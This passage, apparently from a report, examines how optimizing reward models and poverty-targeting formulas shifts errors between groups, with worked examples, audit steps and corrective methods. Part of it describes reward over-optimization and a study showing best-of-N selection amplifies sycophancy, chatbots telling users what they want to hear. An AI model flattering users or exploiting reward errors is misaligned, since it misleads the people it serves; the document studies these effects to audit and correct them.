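Most of these audits score a fixed set of texts, and a chatbot trained on the same reward model may never produce anything like them. RewardBench, for example, includes many pairs in which a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model the other. Suppose a reward model takes one point off answers about disabled people that mention their disability. A good answer that mentions it, and would otherwise score 5, still scores higher than a bad one that doesn't and scores 0. But training compares the chatbot's own attempts, which are often similar in quality. If the better attempt mentions the disability and would otherwise score 2.5, the penalty puts it below one that doesn't and scores 2.0. The measured accuracy gap would then understate the harm. The gap can also overstate the harm, because a penalty on dialect in answers has no direct effect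 if the chatbot writes only standard English.

Testing the chatbot itself avoids this problem but makes causes harder to find, because a difference in its answers could come from the original training text, the reward model or a later stage of training. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, used a language model to compare a chatbot's answers to users with different names. The text audits described here mostly cover open reward models, not the private ones behind the leading commercial chatbots, so an outsider cannot simply combine the two kinds of evidence.

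Choi and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of ten generated answers. With Gemma, the chosen answers were only 19 to 46 percent as toxic as ordinary ones, but with the other two language models they were at least 90 percent as toxic. Choosing among ten answers applies little optimization pressure. Demir and colleagues trained a language model for 1,000 steps to raise the scores they had audited, and Abdel Magid and colleagues repeatedly adjusted images to raise theirs. In both experiments, the optimization introduced or widened differences by race and sex.

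## What happens to group errors when a learned objective is optimized

A proxy means test sorts households that mostly stay the same, whereas a developer uses a reward model to seek out high-scoring answers. The developer may have a chatbot write 16 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the chatbot for thousands of steps until most of its answers score well. Both methods favour answers with unusually high scores, including those that score high only because the reward model overrates them.

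This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A narrower version, more useful for comparing groups, is that as a developer selects harder for a high proxy score, true quality rises by less than the score and may eventually fall. The shortfall can be larger for some groups than for others.

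### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose a chatbot's answers are equally good on average for two groups of users, G and H, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1 for both. The reward model's score is true quality plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for G's prompts and 1.5 for H's, perhaps because H writes in a language that was rare in the training data. For every prompt, the developer generates 16 answers and shows the user the one with the highest score.

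The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 in G and √(1 + 2.25) = 1.80 in H, so the chosen answers score on average 1.97 in G and 3.18 in H. Gao and colleagues show that, in a case like this, expected true quality is the score multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from quality. That share is 1/1.25 in G and 1/3.25 in H, so the chosen answers have an average true quality of 1.58 in G and 0.98 in H.

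| Answers per prompt | Score, G | Score, H | True quality, G | True quality, H |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 5.84 | 2.90 | 1.80 |

As the number of answers rises, H gains less at every step, and the gap in true quality widens from 0.35 with four answers to 1.10 with a thousand. A developer who monitored average scores would instead conclude that H gets the better service, and would grow more confident of this as the number of answers rose. Calibrated scores would reveal the gap but not close it, because the same answer would still score highest.

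Random noise of this kind never makes H's users worse off than a single unselected answer would, but systematic errors can. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, and proves that choosing the best of *N* answers amplifies any behaviour over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. The chance of choosing an answer is proportional to *U*^(*N*−1), where *U* is the share of the chatbot's answers that score lower, so when *N* is large the chosen answer is almost always one of the highest-scoring.

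For example, suppose that 10 percent of the answers to each group's questions repeat a user's mistaken belief. In G, these answers are spread evenly over all scores. In H, they make up half of the answers in the top 1 percent of scores and 9.6 percent of the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers leaves the share of mistaken answers at 10 percent in G but raises it to about 16 percent in H. Choosing from 256 raises H's share to 47 percent. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen answers from each group would see about one from H's top 1 percent, and would probably find no difference between the groups.

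### How training turns a 70/30 split into near unanimity

Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

average reward − λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known solution to this problem, in which the probability of an answer after ideal training is proportional to its original probability times exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's reward.

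In the earlier example of a 70/30 split between answers A and B, A scored 0.85 points higher than B. If the original chatbot wrote the two answers equally often, the odds of A over B after training are (0.7/0.3)^(1/λ).

| Penalty λ | Odds of A against B | Share of answers that are A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,780 to 1 | 99.98% |

The reward model is the same in every row and describes the annotators perfectly. Changing only the penalty reduces the minority's share from 30 percent to almost nothing. Someone who audited only the reward model could not tell these three chatbots apart.

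Even a penalty of 1 reproduces the split only if the original chatbot was equally likely to give either answer. If it wrote A 90 percent of the time, training with that penalty raises A's share to 95 percent. If it wrote A 10 percent of the time, A's share reaches only 21 percent, even though the majority prefers it. When Xiao and colleagues drew two answers from the Llama-2-7B language model, one was usually far more likely than the other. They replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, which brought two small models 29 and 41 percent closer to the reward model's preferences.

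It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reproduce the split. If it writes A 70 percent of the time whoever is asking, users get the answer they prefer 58 percent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always writing A raises that to 70 percent, but the minority never gets the answer it prefers. The stronger objection to near unanimity is that one policy serves people who want different things.

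### Omitted groups and missing intensities

A proxy can also leave a group out altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose proxy covers only some of the attributes that people care about. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The paper proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because until then the system can still take resources from that attribute and use them to raise the proxy.

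The attributes can stand for the quality of service that different groups receive. Suppose four groups each start with a quality of 5, quality cannot go below 0, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. A system that optimizes a proxy, the total quality for the first two groups, raises those groups to 7.07 each and lowers the other two to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while total quality across all four groups falls from 20 to 14.1. Giving an otherwise omitted group a small weight helps it very little. With two groups under the same limit and weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the optimum gives them 9.99 and 0.53.

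Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. Roughly, each extra unit of an attribute must add less and less value relative to the resources it uses, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. These results describe optimization carried to its limit, and developers normally stop well before that. The results also depend on a trade-off between what the proxy includes and what it omits. If one improvement to a chatbot helps every group, raising the proxy score doesn't require taking anything from the groups that the proxy omits.

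Most reward models also omit how much each person cares, as in the Pell Grant example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost with a ratio they call *distortion*: the average utility that the best possible policy would give users, divided by the average utility that the trained policy gives them, in the worst case. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A number *b* sets how closely choices follow utilities. If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

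(*b*/2) × (1 + e^(−*b*)) / (1 − e^(−*b*))

however many users there are. The limit is 1.08 when *b* is 1 and 2.53 when *b* is 5.

An example with *b* = 5 shows how the loss arises. One user in five values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first user picks A 99 percent of the time. The other four have only a weak preference against A, so each still picks it 38 percent of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, just as it would if everybody found all the answers equally good. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the other answers. A developer with many answers to choose from will probably miss A, and the minority that cares about it bears the loss.

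Standard reward-model training can do much worse than this limit, and the losers can be the majority. Suppose, again with *b* = 5, that users value three answers as follows:

| Answer | 97% of users | 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Almost all the comparisons are between A and C or between B and C. B wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons with C, because a few users strongly favor it, and A wins 3.2 percent, so the reward model scores B above A. If the original chatbot almost never writes C, and the limit on KL divergence keeps it from learning to, training can only shift probability between A and B. Nearly all of that probability goes to B, which is worthless to 97 percent of users. In a direct comparison, people would have chosen A over B about 71 percent of the time.

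Gölz and colleagues built this case to find the worst that can happen, and it relies on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the chatbot writes. They leave open how badly standard training can do when the two match and the KL limit still applies. They prove that a different method, Nash learning, always achieves the best possible guarantee. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no permitted alternative beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. But the guarantee is for average utility over all users, so a subgroup can still lose.

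### Experiments on over-optimization

The first careful measurements of the effect date from 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the part of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate smaller proxy models. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell. For choosing the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

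gold score = *d* × (*a* − *c* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which for this method equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants *a* and *c* depend on the proxy model. The formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 answers, went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The experiment did not compare groups, but the formula shows how an average can hide one group's loss. Suppose *a* is 1 for everyone, *c* is 0.2 for a majority of 90 percent, and *c* is 0.5 for the remaining 10 percent, whose answers the proxy scores less accurately. Average quality peaks at about 300 answers per prompt. Compared with no selection, the majority has gained 1.23 points there and the minority has lost 0.19. The minority would have done best with about six answers, so a developer who stops at the average's peak has over-optimized heavily for the minority, though not for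 the majority.

Groups that contribute little data are the likeliest to be in that position. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, and that more data reduced over-optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the data limit the gain. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly with

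√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm of *M* fitted about equally well.

Suppose one group supplies 300,000 comparisons and another 3,000, and neither group's data help the other. Under the formula, the smaller group can still achieve about 80 percent of the larger group's gain, because √(log 3,000 / log 300,000) is 0.80. But its data can support over a third less divergence, about 8.0 compared with 12.6. A single divergence limit for everyone will therefore be too low for the larger group or too high for the smaller one. The theory assumes that rewards are normally distributed and independent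 from answer to answer, and nobody has yet tested this prediction on real groups of users.

Methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, do not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described how the quality of these chatbots changed, with GPT-4 judging quality in place of people.

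A reward model can also fail a group by scoring the answers for that group too similarly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the answers a chatbot is likely to write all get similar scores, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

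They tested this by taking a gold reward model and squeezing its scores together without changing their order. The squeezed version was still 100 percent accurate, but over the same amount of training it improved a chatbot less than ordinary reward models that correctly ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the chatbot's own answers. Long training with the less accurate models can still end in over-optimization. Accuracy matters more when a reward model is used to choose the best of several answers, where no model does better than a perfectly accurate one.

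Equal accuracy for two groups therefore does not imply equal progress in training. If the reward model gives good and bad answers in one dialect nearly the same score, training may improve the chatbot mainly for everyone else. The theorem uses the average variance over all training prompts, so it does not prove this for a single group. An auditor could still easily report the spread of scores for each group alongside accuracy.

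### Measured effects on groups of people

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth give the most direct evidence that optimizing for everyone can leave some groups worse off in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turned each person's ratings into a single comparison, and trained several methods on the comparisons. They then used held-out ratings to measure how much people would like the coffees each method served. The six overlapping groups included people with children, people who work from home, and everyone together.

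Two methods, including Nash learning, learned one policy for the whole population. Both raised average satisfaction compared with serving coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. The table shows distortion in the worst-off group, measured against the best single mix of coffees for that group. The second column comes from a parallel test in which a language model, playing various characters, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

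| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Policy that uses group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With Nash learning, the worst-off group of coffee drinkers got about 78 percent of the satisfaction it could have had, compared with 89 percent with random choice. In the other test, random choice did far worse, partly because two of the six answers were wrong and hardly anyone liked them best. Optimization helps every group when it removes answers that are bad for all groups, but it can hurt some groups when the remaining choices are matters of taste. Both tests are small, and Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgement, partly because those groups' tastes differed from the average.

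Chatbots go through more than one stage of training, so a gap between groups may come from a stage other than preference training. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on preferences. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models before and after each stage. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English and had to name the secret word.

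The original models did about equally badly in all three dialects, with a gap of about 1 percentage point. After imitation and preference training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of the increase came from imitation, which in one model raised accuracy by 36 points for American English, 28 for Nigerian English and 20 for Indian English. Preference training changed little, though in one case it significantly improved results for American English. Every dialect gained overall, so this is evidence of unequal benefits, not of harm to Indian or Nigerian speakers.

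Training meant for English chatbots improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested and never significantly reduced it, whereas the omitted groups in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model could only lose. About 13 percent of one supposedly English set of examples was in other languages, which probably explains part of the gain in the model trained on it. Bengali was an exception on a second task, where all four finished chatbots did worse than the models they came from. One of the training sets contained 71 Bengali examples and another had none.

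The study also tested whether one reward model's bias carried over to the chatbot trained with it. Starling's reward model gave higher average scores to answers that named the United States than to answers that named almost any other country. Its ranking of 19 countries was close to that of Americans in opinion polls. But the chatbot's ranking hardly resembled the reward model's and stayed close to those of other chatbots built on the same language model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the bias did not affect the chatbot because questions about countries were rare in the preference training.

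That explanation fits the experiments by Demir and colleagues and by Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which optimization did introduce or widen differences by race and sex. Both teams optimized the scores on the same kind of material they had audited. A reward model's bias against a group therefore matters most when the training prompts give the chatbot many chances to earn reward from it. Ryan and colleagues studied models from 2023, and developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so preference training may have larger effects today.

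### When people adapt to a poverty score

Poverty scores are optimized too, but by the people being scored, such as the Chilean applicants who bribed social workers. A household can hide a motorcycle or a phone more easily than it can change its roof, so how easily people can change their scores depends on which traits the formula uses and who has them.

Under a quota, a group that learns to lower its predicted consumption takes places from other groups. Suppose two equally poor groups are the same size, the predictions for both have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the programme selects 20 percent of all households. Everyone in the first group learns to lower their predicted log consumption by 0.3, for instance by keeping animals at a relative's house on the day of the interview. The cutoff then drops, and the programme selects about 26 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second.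 The second group loses nearly a third of its places, although its households have changed nothing. Under a fixed cutoff, it would have kept those places and the programme would have cost more.

The likely losers are people who don't know the formula, have nothing to hide, or can't pay an official. A widow who owns no motorcycle gains nothing from learning that the formula counts motorcycles. If her better-off neighbours hide theirs, they look as poor as she does.

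Governments often respond by keeping the weights secret, as Chile did. But secrecy prevents honest applicants from checking their scores, as in Kenya. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) offers a way to publish the formula. The method estimates how hard it is for people to change each behaviour, predicts how they will respond to a given set of weights, and chooses weights that still work after they have responded. In a large field experiment in Kenya, decision rules built this way did better than rules from standard machine learning.

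A rule that resists manipulation can still shift errors between groups. It will tend to put less weight on traits that are easy to change, which may be the most informative ones for some people. If all the houses in a fishing village look alike, boats and phones may be the only visible signs of who is poor there. Giving them less weight moves the rule's predictions for the villagers closer to the average, and a quota would then miss more of the village's poor. Adapting to the rule can also be harder for some groups than for others, so a rule that uses one estimate of that difficulty for everybody would remain easier for some people to manipulate.

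An excluded family can at least learn what the formula counts and adapt to it, honestly or not. Chatbot users have no comparable way to protect themselves. With a reward model, the training process adapts instead, and it exploits scoring errors without anyone intending it to. Most users never see a score and cannot tell that the answer they received was favored because of an error.

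## How to audit a learned objective by group and correct it

The people affected can rarely detect these errors, so someone else has to look for them. Evidence from both fields supports a six-step audit: define the population, check the label, measure errors by group, compare alternative models, measure what happens after selection or training, and repeat the audit as conditions change.

### The six steps

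The auditor starts by listing everyone the system could affect, including people absent from the data. Togo's audit by group left out households without an active phone, which were poorer on average. Registries can leave out far more households. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a review in which the median registry for proxy means tests covered 21 percent of households. If poor households are as likely as others to appear in such a registry, a formula that finds 60 percent of the poor people in it reaches less than 13 percent of all poor people. For a reward model, the auditor's list includes two groups who will be rare in last month's conversations, speakers of languages that hardly appear in the preference data and people who tried the chatbot, got bad answers and left.

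Next, the auditor compares the label with a second measure. The American hospital score predicted spending accurately, and its bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared it with patients' health. For a reward model, the second measure could be whether code runs or whether a doctor agrees with medical advice. The auditor needs this measure only for a sample of cases, so it can be expensive. Suppose doctors reverse 10 percent of the annotators' choices in one language and 25 percent in another. A reward model that matches the annotators perfectly will then choose the worse answer in 25 percent of comparisons in the second language.

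The auditor then measures errors by group, with uncertainty intervals, at the point where the system makes its decisions. For a poverty quota, that point is the cutoff. For a reward model that picks the best of 16 answers, it is the top of the score range, so a test on random pairs can miss the errors that affect which answer is picked. A fixed limit on the gap between groups misleads when the groups differ in size, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. If the true error rate is 25 percent for everyone, the error rate in a sample of 50 people from one group will differ from it by more than 5 percentage points about a third of the time.

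*KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, warns that a test with too little data is no evidence that a gap is absent. It therefore flags very small groups instead of testing them, and reports the smallest gap the audit could have detected. A minimum sample size does not guarantee a precise estimate. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases before it reports a group's error rates, but with 30 cases and an error rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is still about 18 percentage points.

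The fourth step is to compare several models, because equally accurate models can fail different people. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) considers every candidate within one percentage point of the standard model's accuracy and picks the fairest. A developer can do the same with reward models trained from different starting points. But the chosen model may look fairest only by chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied programs that rewrite a language model's instructions many times and keep the best version. In a test on toxic comments that mentioned eight identity groups, the best of 36 versions raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 points. Chance alone would have produced an average gain of 2.7 points. The auditor should therefore test the chosen model again on new data.

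The bias in Amsterdam's pilot reversed between the test and real applications, which shows why the fifth step, measuring outcomes in use, is necessary. For a reward model, the outcome is the quality of the trained chatbot's answers in each group. The auditor should name the worst-served group beforehand and follow it throughout. In one of Marchenko and Somov's tests, a new prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 points for Amharic, initially the worst-served language. The lowest score across all languages rose by only 2.4 points, because German now had the lowest score.

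Auditors have to repeat the audit because populations and models change. Marchenko and Somov found four significant gains for the initially worst group on one language model, but none held on either of two others. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) compares a model before and after an update on the same cases, which measures the change more precisely than separate samples do. With 1,500 cases per version and error rates of 25 percent, separate samples give a margin of error of about 3.1 points for the change. If both versions face the same cases and exactly one version is right on 10 percent of them, the margin is 1.6 points. Ceross and Zhu also want each group's own performance reported, since a gap can close because the better-served group got worse.

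### A plan for three groups of users

Suppose a developer runs a health-information chatbot in Nigeria, and 75 percent of its users write in English, 20 percent in Hausa and 5 percent in Kanuri. The developer hires clinicians who speak each language and asks them to judge pairs of answers without seeing the scores.

| What the audit checks | Sample in each language | Metric | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
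| Label | 1,500 past comparisons | Share of annotators' choices that clinicians reverse | More than 5 points above English |
| Reward model | 1,500 new prompts with 16 answers each | Share of prompts where clinicians prefer a randomly drawn other answer to the top-scoring one | More than 5 points above English |
| Trained chatbot | 1,500 new prompts | Share of prompts where clinicians prefer the new chatbot's answer to the old one's | Below 50% |

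A random sample would need 30,000 conversations to yield 1,500 in Kanuri, so the developer samples each language separately. Each prompt should come from a different person, and some should come from Kanuri speakers recruited outside the chatbot's user base. The plan requires 13,500 judgements, which would take clinicians about 1,125 hours at five minutes per judgement.

A check passes if the whole interval lies on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval lies on the wrong side. If the interval contains the limit, the developer has to collect more judgements before release. Suppose the top-scoring answer loses in 25 percent of English prompts, 26 percent of Hausa prompts and 35 percent of Kanuri prompts. After adjusting for two comparisons with English, the interval for the Hausa gap is −2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, so Hausa passes. The interval for the Kanuri gap is 6.3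 to 13.7 points, so Kanuri fails. With a sample of this size, a language whose true error rate equals that of English has a just over 80 percent chance of passing.

A 5-point limit is a judgement about what matters. The company Anterior used the same tolerance when it audited its own system for approving medical treatment in advance (*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, 2026). Evidence also supports withholding a verdict when the interval includes the limit. When *Same Model, Different People* reran the same models under different numerical settings, 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit changed, and none of the other 43 did.

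The new chatbot can fail the check even if users are happier on average. If its answers win 65 percent of comparisons in English, 58 percent in Hausa and 46 percent in Kanuri, they win about 63 percent overall. But the interval for Kanuri, 43.5 to 48.5 percent, is entirely below 50 percent, so the new chatbot serves Kanuri speakers worse than the old one did.

### Separate thresholds and more data

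The simplest correction changes the decision rule but not the model. An aid programme can give each group its own threshold or quota. This moves programme places between groups but, as with the satellite maps, does not improve the choice of people or districts within them. Someone also has to decide which group needs help. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined two automatic corrections for a commercial early warning system and found that both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. When the groups were defined by gender, the smallest was probably the 42 people in the test set whose gender was unknown.

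Recalibrating a reward model by group often achieves nothing, because the same answer still ranks first. Varying the number of answers the system chooses from for each group is more useful. In the earlier example of over-optimization, choosing from about 300 answers for everyone produced a gain of 1.23 for the majority and a loss of 0.19 for the minority. If the developer instead chose from about 1,400 answers for the majority and six for the minority, the gains would be 1.25 and 0.50. The developer would need to know each user's group when the question arrives, and have enough trusted judgements from each group to find the best number of answers for it.

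Collecting more data where errors are high failed as a remedy in the most relevant test. In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) used 4,595 households from Togo's 2018 survey, matched to phone records. They set a quarter aside for testing, trained a model on a small part of the rest, and then added households in rounds. Two strategies for choosing these households favoured those about which the model was least certain. Three others favoured regions where the model was least accurate, had the largest squared errors, or selected too few people. In 50 simulations of each strategy, none did appreciably better than random sampling, overall or for the worst-served region. One raised precision by about 1 percent but lowered recall, which matters more for aid.

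Soman and colleagues did not explain the failure. Perhaps the phone records contain too little information about poverty in the weakest regions for more interviews to help. The strategies also drew on the same limited pool, so their samples became more alike as they grew. The simulation assumed every interview costs the same, although visiting remote households costs more. It also tested only regions, not small ethnic or language groups.

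More data is more likely to help a group that has very little, as the experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest. Before paying for more, a developer can train the model once on half of the group's comparisons and once on all of them. If the group's error falls from 40 percent to 33 percent with the full set, further data will probably help. If it stays the same, the problem more likely lies in the features or the labels.

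### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead minimizes

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. Another task was to judge whether one sentence contradicted or followed from another. The table gives test accuracy.

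| Task and training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hair colour, standard settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Sentences, standard settings | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences, training stopped early | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

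With standard settings, the networks memorized the training examples. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so group DRO had no worst group to give more weight to. A strong regularization penalty or stopping training early prevented this. Accuracy in the worst group was then 12 to 49 points higher than with ordinary training under the same settings, and average accuracy was 1 to 2 points lower. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for new cases.

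That small loss depends on the correct answers being the same for every group, as they are for hair color: a blond man's hair is blond whoever looks at the picture. But preferences can conflict, as in the earlier 70/30 example. If a chatbot that cannot tell users apart is trained for the worst-off group, it gives each answer half the time. Only 50 percent of users then get what they want, compared with 70 percent if it always gave A.

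*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to chatbots. Its method infers the groups from annotators' choices, so they need not be known in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators' choices, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the chatbot, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

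GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70 percent of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the model predicted 42 percent, worse than a coin toss. In one test, the MaxMin chatbot beat the original model in 58 percent of comparisons by the majority's standard and 56 percent by the minority's, while a chatbot trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data scored 56 and 45 percent. This comparison favors MaxMin, because its reward models seem to have been trained on evenly split data. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on evenly split data scored 56 and 53 percent, and with only 50 test prompts, these differences could be due to chance.

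Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly when the minority supplied less than about 20 percent of the data. Their alternative uses everyone's comparisons to learn features of good answers, and uses each group's own data only to learn how to weight those features. On film reviews, with 1 percent of the data from the minority, it raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 under a perfect reward model. On mathematics problems, it helped when the minority supplied 10 percent or less but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15 and 20 percent, so sharing can hurt a group that has enough data of its own.

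Another weakness of MaxMin-RLHF is that the group with the lowest reward may not be the worst served, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids separate reward models and compares groups by their loss. After each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start at 0.5 each, have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 1, their weights become 0.38 and 0.62.

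Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The method is meant to protect minorities, but the training data treated each country's most popular answer as its preference, which left out minority views within each country. They acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance.

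*TPO* (2026) extends these methods to also guard against shifts in the prompts people write and in the preferences within each group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies them to groups of problems, divided by difficulty, instead of groups of people, so a model described as "group-robust" is not necessarily fair between users.

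### Several reward models, and appeals

When preferences conflict, a developer can keep several reward models and use the one that fits each user. In the 70/30 example, if the system guesses a user's group correctly 80 percent of the time, each group gets its preferred answer 80 percent of the time. That is better on average than always giving A, though the majority gets its preferred answer less often. Separate models also cost more to train, and *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable.

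Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found that personalized reward models, which take a user's history into account, still predict rare preferences badly. The paper's method trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's predictions on that group's comparisons. The final model needs no group labels. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with reweighting, which gives the minority's data more influence.

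| Test | Users | Ordinary | Reweighted | *PAFO* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal-LLM | Minority | 56.7% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Personal-LLM | Majority | 87.9% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| DSP | Minority | 31.5% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| DSP | Majority | 78.8% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

Simple reweighting achieves most of the gain for the minority, but the majority loses 2.4 points on DSP, a loss that *PAFO* avoids. Neither result shows how a chatbot trained on these scores would treat the two groups.

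Appeals can correct individual mistakes that no model would detect, but they are an unreliable guide to group errors, as the programmes in Indonesia and Kenya illustrate. An agency can supplement them by visiting a random sample of rejected households. If a fifth of households are poor, the programme has places for a fifth, and the formula misses half of the poor, then one rejected household in eight is poor. A thousand visits would find about 125 wrongly excluded families, including ones that would never have complained. A chatbot developer can likewise ask speakers of each language to review random conversations, since users who press a feedback button may differ from those who give up.

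### Wider coverage or better predictions

An agency can also reach more of the people its formula misses by enlarging the programme. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares this with improving the formula, using a *prediction-access ratio*, which is the gain in recall from serving more people divided by the gain from better prediction.

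Suppose a programme aims at the poorest fifth of the population, has places for a fifth, and uses predictions with an R² of 0.25. If consumption and predictions are normally distributed, the programme reaches 44 percent of its target group. Adding places for another 10 percent of the population raises this to 58 percent, while raising R² by 0.10 raises it to 49 percent. The gain from expansion is about 2.5 times as large, so expansion is the better investment unless it costs over 2.5 times as much. Small, equal increases in R² and in the share of the population served provably favour expansion whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3 to 50 percent of the population, and the programme is no larger than that group. Better prediction has its largest effect when R² is close to 0 or 1.

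They then used the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. A model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long these people stayed unemployed. About 15 percent of spells lasted more than a year, and an office would have to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers to find three-quarters of these long spells. The measure does not penalize serving people who are not in need, so it suits an interview with a caseworker better than a cash payment.

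The choice affects groups differently. Groups A and B from the earlier example are equally poor, but B is harder to predict.

| Programme | Exclusion error, A | Exclusion error, B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Places for 20%, original predictions | 31% | 61% |
| Places for 20%, B predicted as well as A | 38% | 38% |
| Places for 40%, original predictions | 11% | 30% |

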